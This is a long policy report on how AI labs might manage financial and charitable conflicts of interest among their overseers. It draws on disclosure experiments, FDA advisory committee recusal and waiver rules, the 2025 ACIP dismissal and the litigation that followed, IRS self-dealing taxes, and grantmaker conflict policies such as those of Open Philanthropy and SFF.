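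People also leave things out of their disclosures. US drug and device companies must report what they pay doctors to a federal database called Open Payments, so researchers can compare those reports with what doctors declare. Wayant and colleagues (2018) did this for oncologists who had written up trials of cancer drugs, and found that about a third had not fully disclosed payments from the trial's sponsor. Ziai and colleagues (2018) looked at 100 doctors who had received especially large sums from makers of surgical and medical equipment. These doctors declared a conflict in only about 37% of the articles where the payments were relevant.

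Mismatches can occur without concealment, because companies make mistakes in their reports, authors misremember dates, and people can disagree about whether a payment is relevant to an article. But the gaps are large enough that an unverified disclosure form should not count as a complete list.

AI oversight has no equivalent of Open Payments, though a lab could build a modest substitute. The person who keeps the register could compare overseers' declarations with the lab's own records of payments and donations and with major funders' published grants. That person should not report to an overseer whose form is under review. The comparison would still miss private promises and pending applications, so the form has to ask about them directly.

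### What happened when advisors disclosed

Even complete and accurate disclosure may not improve decisions. Loewenstein, Cain and Sah observe in *The Limits of Transparency* that virtually every conflict of interest policy relies on disclosure. Experiments give some reason to doubt that disclosure deserves this confidence.

The best-known experiment on disclosure is by Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*. They divided 147 students into advisors and estimators, and the estimators guessed the value of six jars of coins. Advisors could examine each jar closely and knew it held between $10 and $30. Estimators received an advisor's suggestion, then saw the jar for about ten seconds from three feet away. Estimators earned up to $5 for an accurate guess.

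In one group, advisors also earned more when the estimator was accurate. In the other two, advisors earned more when the estimator guessed too high, up to $5.50. One of these groups of estimators saw a prominent note about the advisor's incentive, and the other did not. The jars held $18.16 on average. Cain gives these results in a dissertation of the same title:

| Average | No conflict | Undisclosed conflict | Disclosed conflict |
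|---|---|---|---|
| Advisor's suggestion | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Suggestion minus the advisor's private estimate | $0.82 | $3.32 | $7.10 |
| Estimator's guess | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Size of the estimator's error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |
| Estimator's earnings per round | $1.64 | $1.59 | $1.25 |

Disclosure made the advice worse, as advisors with a disclosed conflict exaggerated more than twice as much as those with an undisclosed one. Estimators trusted the advice less, but not by enough to offset the exaggeration. The average suggestion rose by $4.00, while the gap between suggestion and guess widened by only $2.47. Cain suggests that advisors may exaggerate more because they expect their audience to discount the advice, and that they may feel less guilty about misleading someone who has been warned. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2011), in *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect*,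 examined both mechanisms in further studies.

The coin experiment has weaknesses. The drop in estimators' earnings after disclosure narrowly missed the usual standard of statistical significance. Students also tended to undervalue the jars, so inflated advice sometimes moved them closer to the true value. The average guess under disclosure was almost exactly right, although individual guesses were further off.

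A second experiment avoided some of these problems. It involved 261 people and four houses near the university that had sold for about $190,000 on average. Each estimator kept the same advisor for four rounds and had details of every house, and advisors wrote out the disclosure by hand. On average, advisors suggested about $204,000 when they had no conflict, $236,137 when they had an undisclosed conflict, and $255,394 when they disclosed one. This time disclosure led estimators to discount the advice significantly, and discounting generally made their guesses more accurate. Even so, Cain reports effects on earnings similar to those in the first experiment.

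Other laboratory studies have found benefits from disclosure. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, argue that these studies often make it unrealistically clear that the advisor is lying. In medicine, and probably in AI oversight, an advisor with a conflict may sincerely believe the advice, so listeners have no obvious lie to correct for. But an overseer has a reputation to protect and colleagues who can ask questions, unlike the anonymous students. The experiments are better evidence that disclosure can backfire than of how often it would in a boardroom.

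### Pressure on the people who hear a disclosure

A disclosure can also make bad advice harder to refuse. In *The Burden of Disclosure*, Sah, Loewenstein and Cain (2013) asked people to choose between two lotteries on the advice of someone who gained if they picked the worse one. When the advisor disclosed this, people trusted the advice less but were more likely to follow it. Rejecting it would have suggested that they thought the advisor was corrupt, and some felt pressure to help the advisor once they knew the advisor stood to gain.

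The pressure eased when someone other than the advisor made the disclosure, or when the disclosure was not common knowledge between the advisor and the person choosing. It also eased when people could choose in private or change their minds later.

Boards can copy most of these conditions. Suppose the trustee opens a meeting by announcing that her charity has applied to a founder's foundation, then recommends a candidate the founder supports. Her colleagues may find it awkward to object in front of her. Objecting would be easier if the secretary had circulated the information beforehand, and if the others discussed the candidate after she left and voted by secret ballot. They could also wait a few days before making the vote final.

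### When disclosure is enough

Publishing ties can change behaviour even when no one orders a change, though not always as intended. *Keeping a Clean Reputation* reviews studies of laws that make drug companies' payments to doctors public. After Massachusetts passed such a law, doctors there prescribed fewer branded and generic antidepressants, antipsychotics and statins. This may not have been good for patients, since some may have needed the drugs. The federal law had little effect on average payments but concentrated larger sums on fewer doctors. In states that required public disclosure, payments fell for doctors who had accepted less than $100 and rose for those who had accepted more.

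If AI funders responded the same way, publication might discourage small gifts but not the large grants that matter most. It would still give journalists and researchers a record to examine, and some overseers might turn down a consultancy they would be embarrassed to list.

Disclosure alone can be enough when the tie is small and the audience can check the advice or get it elsewhere. If an outside evaluator publishes its methods and funding, and other groups can repeat the tests, readers don't have to rely on the evaluator's impartiality. Disclosure is not enough when the evidence is confidential or the audience cannot respond. For example, people who read that a trustee's charity depends on a founder cannot attend the Trust's meetings, see the safety reports or replace the trustee.

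In those cases someone with authority has to receive the disclosure and decide what to do. They might ask the overseer to leave the discussion, commission a second opinion, or record why the overseer may take part, as US medical advisory committees do with published waivers. The person deciding must not have the same tie. If every trustee's employer had applied to the same fund, nobody independent could decide which trustees should step aside, even if they all fully disclosed this to one another.

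## When to step aside: the rules of medical advisory committees

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether new medicines can go on sale. Many of the people who understand a new drug best have worked for its maker or a rival, a problem that AI labs may share. The FDA consults such people through advisory committees, which discuss a product and often vote on it, but the agency makes the final decision. Most members are doctors and scientists whom the government appoints as "special government employees". This makes them subject to the same criminal conflict of interest law as full-time officials, even if they serve for only a few days a year.

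### One advisor's route to a meeting

Suppose the FDA invites a cardiologist to a meeting about a new heart drug. She first fills in a financial report, Form 3410. The FDA's *Introduction to Conflicts of Interest* (2024) explains that advisors use this form to list interests that may conflict with the meeting's topic. Officials then compare her answers with the agenda. The FDA's *Public Availability of Advisory Committee Members' Financial Interest Information and Waivers* (2014) says that they repeat this check before each meeting, once they know the topics. They look for ties to the sponsor (the company seeking approval), to competing firms and to any other organisation the decision could affect.

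Officials may clear her to take part, tell her to stay out, or grant a waiver. The outcome depends on the kind of tie as well as its size:

| The cardiologist's tie | Likely result |
|---|---|
| She owns $9,000 of the sponsor's shares | Cleared, because the holding is below $15,000 |
| Her husband owns $10,000 of a rival's shares | Cleared, because the couple's affected shares total less than $25,000 |
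| Her university has a $250,000 contract with the sponsor to test the drug | Recusal, unless the FDA grants a waiver |
| She stopped consulting for the sponsor eight months ago | Probably recusal, unless an official authorises her to take part |
| She sits, unpaid, on the board of a patients' charity that gets 30% of its income from the rival | No automatic recusal, but a possible appearance of conflict |

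The first three results follow from the criminal law and its exceptions, and the fourth from a separate rule on appearances. The charity seat most resembles an AI overseer's typical tie, and both sets of rules handle it least well.

### Whose interests count as the advisor's own

Section 208 of the U.S. Code's *Crimes and Criminal Procedure* title makes it an offence for officials to take part "personally and substantially" in a matter in which they know they have a financial interest. The ban also covers the financial interests of an official's spouse, minor children and business partners, of any organisation the official works for or serves as an officer, director or trustee, and of anyone with whom the official is negotiating about a job.

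Under section 208, the charity's financial interests therefore count as the cardiologist's even if the cardiologist's seat on its board is unpaid. In this respect section 208 is stricter than the SEC's Item 404, but it does not cover the financial interests of the charity's donors.

Under Section 208, taking part in a matter includes recommending, advising and investigating, as well as deciding and approving. A conflicted advisor who speaks on a matter and then abstains from the vote has therefore still taken part. A lab that copied this wording would cover non-voting board observers.

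A violation can bring up to a year in prison, or up to five years if it is wilful. Prosecutions are rare. TRAC's *Acts affecting a personal financial interest*, a page from a database of federal court cases, lists two for the 2026 fiscal year. Most of the law's effect probably comes from officials who screen advisors beforehand, and from advisors who skip meetings rather than risk a criminal charge.

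### Which decisions count

Section 208 applies only to a "particular matter", which the FDA describes as one focused on the interests of specific people or of "a discrete and identifiable class of persons". Approving one company's heart drug is a particular matter involving specific parties. New testing requirements for all makers of heart drugs would also be a particular matter, but one of general applicability. A debate about how the country should pay for health care would be too broad to count.

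At an AI lab, a decision to release one model would resemble the drug approval. A testing standard for every lab that trains very large models would resemble the general requirements, since only a handful of companies would have to meet it. An overseer's views on whether society should welcome advanced AI would not concern a particular matter.

The decision must also have a direct and predictable effect on the financial interest. Ethics officials look for a close causal link, which excludes gains that depend on a string of uncertain events. The university's contract meets this test if rejection of the drug would end the trial. The charity's income probably does not, because the rival might lose sales if the FDA approved the drug, but it could then cut its donations, leave them unchanged, or raise them to win back goodwill.

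### Small holdings and the FDA's cap

Officials would waste a lot of time if every share in a pension account led to recusal, so the Office of Government Ethics, which writes the ethics rules for the executive branch, exempts small holdings. Part 2640 of the Code of Federal Regulations (1996) has separate provisions for mutual funds, individual securities and miscellaneous interests. The Federal Register (2002) records the increase in the best-known limit, for shares in the companies directly involved, from $5,000 to $15,000. The main limits are:

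| Type of holding | Limit |
|---|---|
| Shares in companies that are parties to the matter | $15,000 in total |
| Shares in all affected companies, including those that are not parties | $25,000 in total |
| Shares affected by a matter of general applicability | $25,000 in any one company and $50,000 in all |
| Funds that specialise in the affected industry | $50,000 in total |

These limits apply to the combined holdings of the official, their spouse and their minor children. The exemptions for shares cover only publicly traded ones, so under the same rule, an overseer of an AI lab could not have used the exemption for Anthropic stock before the company listed in November 2026. Diversified mutual funds are exempt whatever their value.

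Part 2640 has two further exemptions, which concern employers and charities. Under one, an advisory committee member may take part in a matter of general applicability that affects his or her employer, as long as it affects the employer no differently from others of its kind. For example, a university scientist can advise on rules that apply to all clinical trials.

The other exemption applies when a charity owns publicly traded shares in an affected company. The charity's employees and its unpaid directors and trustees may take part if the matter affects only the charity's investments, they do not choose those investments, and the charity is otherwise no more than an investor in the company or an ordinary customer. This is reasonable for a hospital whose endowment holds hundreds of stocks, but the exemption has no dollar limit, so it would be too broad for a foundation with most of its assets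 in one AI lab. A lab that adopts the exemption should cap the holding, for example at 5% of the charity's assets.

Advisors need a waiver for interests above the exemptions, and the FDA limits waivers too. The FDA's *Procedures for Determining Conflict of Interest and Eligibility for Participation* (2008) set a general cap of $50,000 on the disqualifying interests of an advisor and immediate family, above which the agency generally would not consider a waiver. This guidance does not bind the FDA, but the agency's 2024 slides still refer to it as the procedure it follows.

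An employer's interests can be much larger. The FDA's template for disclosing waived interests has bands up to $50,000 for personal and family interests, and past $300,000 for imputed interests, such as an employer's. The difference is reasonable, since the cardiologist would gain far less personally from a $250,000 contract with her university than from $250,000 of shares. Still, the contract might pay for her laboratory and the salaries of people she hired. A better cap on employers' interests would depend on how much of the person's own programme the money supports.

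### Waivers, and who gets to read them

Section 208 has two tests for individual waivers. For a regular employee, the appointing official must find that the interest is not substantial enough to affect the integrity of the employee's work. For a special government employee on an advisory committee, the official must instead certify in writing that the need for the person's services "outweighs the potential for a conflict of interest".

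The second test is easier to meet when an expert is hard to replace, even if the conflict is large. A 2007 law held the FDA to a stricter standard, requiring it to show that a waiver was necessary to obtain "essential expertise", but Congress removed that requirement in 2012. Agencies now weigh their need for the expert against the conflict, with no rule for how much each counts, so an agency that wants a particular advisor can usually justify a waiver.

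Publication puts some pressure on the FDA to make that judgment carefully. Other agencies must release a waiver only when someone asks for a copy. Section 379d-1 of the *Food and Drugs* title of the U.S. Code requires the FDA to post the type, nature and size of the waived interest, and its reasons for the waiver, at least 15 days before the meeting. If the FDA learns of an interest less than 30 days before the meeting, it must post the information as soon as practicable and no later than the day of the meeting. The cardiologist's entry would name the sponsor, describe the university's contract and put its value at $100,001 to $300,000. The FDA could also let her speak but not vote.

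A lab could publish the same information about its overseers, except trade secrets. Publishing it fifteen days before a decision would give staff, investors or journalists time to suggest a better-placed expert or report a tie the overseer had left out. For an urgent safety decision, the lab could use the FDA's fallback and publish on the day of the decision, or soon afterwards if the model's existence is still confidential.

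The same law requires the FDA to ask medical societies, universities, patient groups and companies to suggest experts at least every 180 days. Each year the FDA also tells Congress how many of the people it contacted did not serve because of a potential conflict, and how many did not serve for other reasons. AI labs could publish similar counts.

Some evidence suggests that qualified experts without conflicts are scarce in medicine. The Gray Sheet's *Study Supports FDA Advisory Committee Conflict-Of-Interest Waivers* describes an analysis that found assembling committees with no conflicts would be expensive and slow, and would probably exclude many of the best-qualified candidates. The analysis deserves some caution because the FDA commissioned it and had an interest in keeping its waivers. The best-qualified candidates also may not give the best advice if they depend on the sponsor.

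### The rule on appearances

The FDA's *Procedures for Evaluating Appearance Issues and Granting Authorizations* (2016) describes a second round of screening, for ties that section 208 does not cover but that may make a member seem biased. The underlying rule is the Office of Government Ethics' *Personal and business relationships* (2025), or section 2635.502. It applies when a person or organisation close to an official is a party to a matter or represents a party. If a reasonable person who knew the relevant facts would question the official's impartiality, the official should stay out unless the agency decides otherwise.

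The rule defines "close" fairly broadly. It includes close relatives, the employers of a spouse, parent or child, and anyone with whom the official has or seeks a financial relationship beyond routine purchases. It also includes any organisation the official served in the past year as an employee, consultant, director or trustee. The cardiologist's consulting work ended eight months ago, so it still counts. If it had ended 18 months ago, it would not count automatically, but the three-year lookback suggested for an AI overseer's register would include it.

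The rules cover charities and campaign groups in which an official is an "active participant". Officials are active participants if they hold office in an organisation, speak for it, help direct it or spend significant time promoting its programmes. Paying dues or giving money is not enough. In one of the Office of Government Ethics' examples, a tax official chairs the annual fundraising drive of a group that wants to restore a Victorian railway station. The official should not help decide whether the group keeps its tax exemption, even with no suggestion that the restoration is improper or that the official earns anything from it.

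Under this test, an overseer who chairs a group campaigning for slower AI development would have a relevant tie to the group, but one who donates $100 a year to it would not. The rule also states that it gives no reason to exclude people for their political, religious or moral views. A reputation for honesty does not exempt an official from the test.

The agency may authorise someone to take part despite the appearance of a conflict if its interest in having that person outweighs the doubts a reasonable outsider would have. It can consider how close the relationship is, how much money is at stake, how much discretion the person has, how sensitive the matter is and how hard it would be to find someone else. For example, suppose a tax auditor's child takes a junior management job at the company being audited, near the end of a long, complex audit. The agency might let the auditor finish because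 nobody else knows the case as well and others will review the result. Once authorised, an official cannot withdraw on the same grounds, which prevents people from using the tie to avoid an awkward decision.

The rule's automatic tests apply only when a relevant person or organisation is a party or represents one, or when the matter would affect the finances of someone in the official's household. Under a general provision, officials should also consider other circumstances that might raise doubts. In another example, an official tests a jet engine made by a division that the official's lifelong best friend runs. Friendship is not on the list of close relationships, but the official would be right to worry that it might raise doubts.

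### What the federal rules would mean for the trustee

Suppose the trustee who runs a charity were a federal advisor and had to make three decisions. If the lab asked her to help decide on a grant to her own charity, section 208 would bar her from taking part, because the charity employs her and the decision would directly affect its finances.

She might instead have to decide whether to elect a founder to the board while his foundation was considering her charity's $3 million application. Section 208 probably would not apply, because the election itself would not change the charity's finances. The general provision on appearances would apply, and she would have trouble persuading a reasonable outsider that the application was irrelevant.

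Her third decision is between two candidates who have no connection to her charity, one of whom is more willing to delay products for safety reasons. Neither rule clearly requires her to step aside, because a delay would lead to a smaller donation only through several uncertain steps. Yet this conflict would come up most often in her job. Federal rules are better suited to advisors who look at one product at a time than to people who choose a company's directors, so a lab that simply copied those rules would miss much of the problem.

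### How conflicted advisors voted

The case for recusal partly depends on whether ties change votes. *Financial Conflict of Interest Disclosure and Voting Patterns at Food and Drug Administration Drug Advisory Committee Meetings* (Lurie et al., 2006) examined 221 meetings held between 2001 and 2004. At least one member or voting consultant disclosed a conflict at 73% of the meetings, but only 1% of committee members missed a discussion because of recusal. It found a weak link between some types of conflict and voting. Excluding everyone with a conflict would have made the vote somewhat less favourable to the drug at most meetings, but would not have changed the majority's position at any of them.

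These results predate the 2008 cap, and they cover votes but not what conflicted members said in discussion. A persuasive member could shift several colleagues' votes, and removing only that member's own vote would not reveal it. The finding about majorities also depends on committee size. If everyone else were equally likely to vote either way, one vote would decide the result about 23% of the time on a committee of 13, and 38% of the time on a board of five. Many bodies that oversee AI labs are small, so a bias that rarely matters at the FDA could matter more there.

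*Revisiting Financial Conflicts of Interest in FDA Advisory Committees* (Pham-Kanter, 2014) uses more data, covering 15,739 votes by 1,379 members at meetings from 1997 to 2011, and separates members by how many companies they had ties with. An odds ratio compares one group's odds of voting for the sponsor with those of members who had no ties, so a ratio of 1 means no difference. The last column shows what each ratio would mean if members without ties supported the sponsor 60% of the time, a figure chosen for illustration.

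| Member's financial ties | Odds ratio | Support for the sponsor if the baseline were 60% |
|---|---|---|
| Only with the sponsor | 1.49 | 69% |
| With the sponsor and its competitors | 1.16, not statistically significant | 64% |
| Seat on an advisory board for the sponsor only | 4.97 | 88% |

Members with ties to several companies may care less about pleasing any one of them, or companies may seek them out because they are prominent experts. The study cannot show that the ties caused the votes, since a doctor who already admires a company's research is more likely to join its advisory board. The data are also consistent with a modest bias, so we cannot conclude from the 1.16 that multiple ties are harmless.

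For AI labs, the results suggest paying more attention to dependence on a single source than to the number of entries in a register. An overseer whose charity gets small grants from five foundations that have invested in rival labs may be less of a concern than one whose charity relies on a single founder. The comparison is loose, however, because Pham-Kanter studied money from companies, and because five foundations could share the same donor or the same view of AI.

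### The dismissal of an entire vaccine committee

On 9 June 2025, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the US health secretary, announced that he was removing all 17 members of the Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices (ACIP). The committee advises the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) on who should receive which vaccines. When the CDC adopts the committee's recommendations, they affect insurance coverage and a federal programme that provides vaccines to children.

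Kennedy wrote in the *Wall Street Journal* that the committee had "persistent conflicts of interest" and had become a rubber stamp for vaccines. He said most members had received substantial funding from drug companies. He also cited votes on a rotavirus vaccine in the 1990s by members with ties to companies developing such vaccines, and a 2009 report by his department's inspector general.

The inspector general's review of the CDC's advisory committees for 2007 did find serious weaknesses. The CDC had certified disclosure forms with at least one omission for 97% of members, and had failed to identify or resolve a potential conflict for 64%. But the review covered many committees besides ACIP, and an omission on a form is not itself a conflict. The evidence was also about 18 years old when Kennedy dismissed ACIP's members, most of whom had joined only recently.

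In a 2025 study in the medical journal *JAMA*, Genevieve Kanter and colleagues found that the share of ACIP members reporting a conflict fell from 43% in 2000 to 5% in 2024, or about one person on a committee of 17. These figures rely on members' own reports, which may be incomplete, given the inspector general's findings.

Kennedy's statement about drug company money and the *JAMA* figures could both be accurate, because they measure different things. A paediatrician who ran a company's vaccine trial ten years ago has received industry funding, but may have no conflict in a vote today on another company's product. ACIP members with current ties could also abstain from the votes those ties affected. Kennedy treated past funding as a reason to distrust the whole committee, whereas under federal conflict law, officials examine each person's interests in each matter.

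The dismissed members defended their work in *JAMA* and warned that the removals had weakened the country's vaccine programme. The department's announcement gave a second reason for the "clean sweep", which was that the administration could not otherwise have appointed a majority of the committee until 2028. The person making the accusation therefore also stood to gain control of the committee, though this does not prove that the concern about conflicts was insincere.

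AI labs could face a similar dispute. A chief executive who wanted to remove a cautious trustee could object to the donors behind the trustee's charity, and the objection might be fair. A policy can make conflict rules harder to misuse by requiring a written finding about each person that names the decisions the tie affects and explains why recusal would not be enough. Whoever makes that finding should not also choose the replacement.

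### What the courts and the government did next

The American Academy of Pediatrics and other medical groups sued over the new appointments and changes to vaccine policy. *US appeals court weighs block on Kennedy's vaccine panel appointments* (Raymond, 2026) reports that on 16 March 2026 Brian Murphy, a federal judge in Boston, blocked 13 of Kennedy's appointees from serving. Murphy based his ruling on the Federal Advisory Committee Act, which requires balanced committees, not on whether the old members had conflicts. He found that Kennedy had chosen "distinctly unqualified" people for a body of vaccine experts. He also set aside votes the new committee had taken and blocked a cut in the number of routinely recommended childhood vaccines.

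The government appealed only the part about the 13 appointees. At a hearing on 6 October, its lawyer argued that the order had left the committee without enough members to act, and that the court might block any new appointments too. The plaintiffs' lawyer said the order protected public health. Some of the three appeal judges had doubts about how Murphy had written the order. David Barron, the chief judge, said Murphy had not explained in it why the law allowed him to block the appointees, and that it was hard to tell "precisely what harm this relief was designed to address".

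By then the committee had cancelled two meetings and had not met since the March order. The government had also given it a new charter in June. *ACIP disruption leaves vaccine policy questions unresolved* (IDSA Reporter, 2026), published by an infectious disease society that is one of the plaintiffs, reports a former CDC director's view that the charter narrows the committee's role in recommending vaccines. She said several decisions were waiting, including whether to recommend an extra early dose of measles vaccine during the current outbreak. Medical societies have issued their own advice, but Jason Goldman, a former president of the American College of Physicians, called this "a Band-Aid" and said the societies lacked the resources to replace a working committee. The health department is accepting nominations for new members until 31 December 2026.

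## How foundations handle grants that touch their own insiders

For directors of US foundations, the main federal penalty for a conflict of interest is a tax, whereas a federal advisor who takes part in a matter despite a conflict may be committing a crime. The tax applies to deals with insiders, but not to grants that help the charities insiders run. This matters for AI oversight because lab founders may give much of their money through foundations, and some overseers run charities that would like to receive it.

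### A ban for private foundations, a fairness test for public charities

US tax law separates private foundations, which usually get their money from one person, family or company, from public charities, which draw on a wider group of donors. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) oversees both. The law calls insiders "disqualified persons". At a private foundation, they include directors, officers, large donors, their close relatives, and companies in which these people own a large stake.

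Self-dealing is a transaction between a charity and the insiders who control or fund it. The Internal Revenue Code's *§ 4941*, enacted in 1969, in effect bans it at private foundations by taxing it. The ban covers sales, leases, loans, and any other direct or indirect use of the foundation's money or property for an insider's benefit. Narrow exceptions allow a foundation to pay an insider a reasonable amount for personal services it needs, and allow an insider to lend it money without interest or let it use an office for free, provided the purpose is charitable. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Imposition of initial taxes*, insiders owe the tax even if they did not know that the deal was self-dealing.

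Section 4958 of the Internal Revenue Code lets public charities deal with insiders on fair terms. According to the IRS's *Treasury Decision 8978* (2002), it taxes transactions that give "excess economic benefits" to someone in a position to exercise substantial influence over the charity.

In this example, a director sells her organisation an office building worth $1 million for $1.2 million, and a fellow director approves the sale knowing that it breaks the rules. The table uses the rates in the IRS's *Taxes on self-dealing* and *Intermediate sanctions*, and the Code of Federal Regulations' *Taxes on Excess Benefit Transactions*. It assumes one year's tax and no change in the building's value.

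| | Private foundation | Public charity |
|---|---|---|
| Amount subject to tax | $1.2 million, the whole price | $200,000, the excess |
| First tax on the seller | $120,000 (10%) | $50,000 (25%) |
| Further tax if she does not correct the deal | $2.4 million (200%) | $400,000 (200%) |
| First tax on the director who approved it | $20,000 (5% would be $60,000, but the law sets a maximum) | $20,000 (10%) |
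| First tax on the seller if the price had been a fair $1 million | $100,000 | None |

To correct the deal at the private foundation, the seller would have to take the building back and return the money. At the public charity, she could repay the excess in cash and the charity could keep the building. Even if she charged the private foundation only $800,000 as a favour, she would still owe $100,000 in tax, because the tax is based on the greater of the price and the market value.

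The ban means the IRS doesn't have to prove that a deal was unfair, but it also makes foundations turn down some good deals. Public charities can accept those deals, but they need a way to show the terms were fair.

### How a charity earns a presumption of fairness

Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2019), a public charity that follows three steps gets a presumption that an insider's pay is reasonable, or that property changed hands at market value. The IRS can overturn the presumption only with evidence that outweighs the data the charity relied on.

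The charity must get approval in advance from its board, or another authorised body, with no conflicted members taking part. The seller of the building may answer questions but must leave before the others debate and vote. Her relatives also have a conflict, as does anyone who works under her direction, receives pay that she approves, or has a material financial interest in the sale. A member also cannot approve her deal if she has approved, or will approve, a deal that benefits that member.

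The approving body must also rely on comparable data, such as an independent appraisal of the building or offers from open bidding. In one of the regulation's examples, with its amounts read as thousands of dollars, a university pays its president $600,000 based on a national survey showing salaries of $100,000 to $700,000. That survey is inadequate because it doesn't separate large universities from small ones. A survey of similar universities in the same area, showing salaries of $200,000 to $300,000, would support a salary of $275,000. A charity with yearly receipts below $1 million needs pay data from only three comparable organisations, which a board member could collect by telephone.

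The last step is to record the terms, the date, who was present for the debate, who voted, the data and its source, and what any conflicted member did. The charity must write this record within 60 days of the final action or before the body's next meeting, whichever is later. A board that goes outside the range in its data must also explain why.

A deal can be fair even if the organization skips these steps. The Nonprofit Law Blog's *Rebuttable Presumption of Reasonableness Procedures* suggests they may be needlessly burdensome for a small charity paying an insider obviously less than the market price.

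### Grants that bring no personal gain

Suppose the trustee who helps elect an AI lab's directors also joins the board of the founder's private foundation while it is still considering her charity's request for $3 million. The grant would pay for the charity's programmes and would not change her salary.

Section 4941 often allows a foundation director to vote for a $3 million grant to the charity that employs her, because the benefit goes to the charity and not to her. That could change if the grant paid her a bonus or the charity used it to rent a building she owned. Under the same section, she would owe tax if she sold the foundation a $500 desk. State law might still stop her from voting on the grant, since foundation directors also owe a duty of loyalty, though how much that duty requires depends on the state and the facts.

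Foundations often want directors who know the fields they fund, and many such people run hospitals, universities or research groups. Banning every grant to a director's employer would either drive those directors away or cut off good grantees. But an overseer's charitable ties usually create this kind of conflict, so the protection has to come mostly from the foundation's own policy.

Neither section 4941 nor section 4958 of the tax code would apply to grants the Anthropic Public Benefit Fund made to its managers' charities, because the fund is not a tax-exempt charity.

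A foundation could adapt the three steps to grants even where the law doesn't require it to. For comparable data, it could use the budgets and past results in other applications for similar work. If the trustee's charity wanted $3 million to train 100 researchers and two other groups offered similar training for $2 million, the foundation would have to explain the difference in its record.

### The IRS sample policy

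The IRS's *Sample Conflict of Interest Policy* (2023) is an obvious starting point for a foundation that has no policy. It is optional, but according to the Council on Foundations' *Conflicts of Interest and Form 1023*, the application for tax exemption asks new charities whether they have adopted a policy consistent with the sample, and those that answer "no" face further questions.

Applied to the trustee's $3 million request, the IRS procedure would run as follows:

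1. She tells the board about her salary from the charity and any other material facts.
2. She leaves while the other directors discuss and vote on whether she has a conflict.
3. If they decide that she does, she may make a presentation about the grant, but must leave before the discussion and vote.
4. The chair may appoint someone without an interest to look for alternatives.
5. The board considers whether it could reasonably get a better result without a conflict. If it can't, the disinterested directors decide by majority vote whether the grant is fair and in the foundation's best interest.
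6. The minutes record her interest, the board's finding, who was present, what alternatives it discussed, and the votes.

Directors also sign a yearly statement that they have read the policy and agree to follow it. If the board suspects that someone has failed to disclose an interest, it must let that person explain before it takes disciplinary action.

The presentation in step 3 is a weak point. Under the rules for federal advisors, recommending the grant would already count as taking part. The presentation also goes further than the presumption of fairness allows, since a conflicted member may meet the others "only to answer questions". A foundation could adopt that narrower wording instead.

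The sample also covers only financial interests. It covers the trustee because she draws a salary, but if she chaired the charity without pay, she could vote on the grant without disclosing anything. The sample applies only to directors, principal officers and members of committees with board powers, although a junior employee may write the recommendation that the board approves. The Margaret A. Cargill Philanthropies' *Conflict of Interest Policy* also applies to employees and board-appointed advisors.

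### From Open Philanthropy's policy to Coefficient Giving's

Open Philanthropy's policy covered far more kinds of ties than the IRS sample policy but was more flexible about how to handle them. According to the summary it published under its old name, staff who investigated grants had to list relatives, romantic partners, close friends, past employers, mentors, and anyone who supported them financially, if those ties might overlap with their grants. They had to update the list at least once a year.

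The legal team then decided how to handle each tie, consulting leadership and sometimes the investigator. It could have the investigator disclose the tie to the other people approving the grant, ask an independent reviewer to assess the grant, or take the investigator off it. The choice depended on how strong the conflict was, how great the risk of bias or apparent unfairness was, and whether another suitable reviewer was available. An investigator could therefore keep working on a grant to a close friend's organisation if the approvers knew about the friendship. As with federal waivers, the legal team might also tolerate a strong tie because the person was hard to replace.

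In its public description of a $30 million grant to OpenAI in 2017, Open Philanthropy disclosed that Holden Karnofsky, who led Open Philanthropy at the time, was engaged to Daniela Amodei. Her brother Dario worked at OpenAI and was a technical advisor to Open Philanthropy. Karnofsky also joined OpenAI's board as part of the arrangement. These ties don't prove that the grant was a mistake, but a legal team that reports to the head of an organisation is poorly placed to decide whether that person should step aside.

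Coefficient Giving's *Conflict of Interest Policy* keeps most of the earlier text, including the range of responses, in which recusal is one option and not the rule. The main addition is that Coefficient Giving now generally discourages staff from joining nonprofit boards, especially those of grantees and potential grantees, because a director's duty of loyalty can conflict with the job. It allows exceptions and suggests that staff consider becoming board observers instead. An observer avoids a director's legal duties but may still grow attached to the organisation, so either tie belongs on the investigator's list.

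Another change is that the legal team now "recommends mitigation measures", whereas it used to prepare a list of "material conflicts" that required investigators to take certain steps. This may be less of a weakening than it seems, because the new text still refers to "required" steps and investigators must still tell their managers and other approvers about the conflict. The old and new texts are both public summaries of a longer internal policy, so the new wording does not necessarily mean that the practice has changed.

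### Recommenders who are also applicants

The Survival and Flourishing Fund organises grant rounds for Jaan Tallinn, the early Anthropic investor, and relies on people from the field to judge applications. Its *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) reports that the round had twelve "recommenders" and produced $34.33 million in recommended grants. Each recommender estimates how much good additional money would do at each applicant. Tallinn decides how far to defer to each recommender, and software turns the estimates into grant amounts, to which he can make final adjustments.

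According to participants in earlier rounds, the fund's recommenders declare their ties at the start, and the others vote on whether they should recuse themselves. A recused recommender may answer questions about an applicant but can't join the discussion or allocate money to that applicant. When colleagues vote for recusal, this is stricter than Coefficient Giving's policy, under which an investigator with a conflict may continue.

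Two of the 2025 recommenders, Malo Bourgon and Nate Soares, led the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that warns about the dangers of superintelligent AI. MIRI was also an applicant, and was recommended for $1,607,000. Bourgon and Soares were on the six-person Main Track, which accounted for only $46,000 of that sum, while the three-person Freedom Track accounted for the other $1,561,000. This is consistent with the two having recused themselves, because the other four Main Track members could have recommended the $46,000 without them, but the announcement does not list recusals, which would have settled the question in a line or two.

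A recusal rule based only on applicants' names can miss ties to the charities that receive the money. The Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended $593,000 for the Eisenstat Research Program, a project separate from MIRI, but listed MIRI as the receiving charity for half of it. MIRI may simply have passed that half on to the project, but a policy should say whether MIRI's leaders can take part in such a decision.

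Recusal also hurts an applicant's chances relatively little in this system, which favours projects that at least one recommender is excited to fund. Nor does it address relationships between recommenders. Two recommenders who run charities can each step aside when the group discusses their own and still hope that the other will be generous. The tax rule on exchanged favours addresses a version of this problem, and a fund could adopt it by flagging any pair of recommenders who support each other's organisations. The 2025 figures do not show that such an exchange took place, but outsiders cannot check everyone because three of the twelve recommenders remained anonymous.

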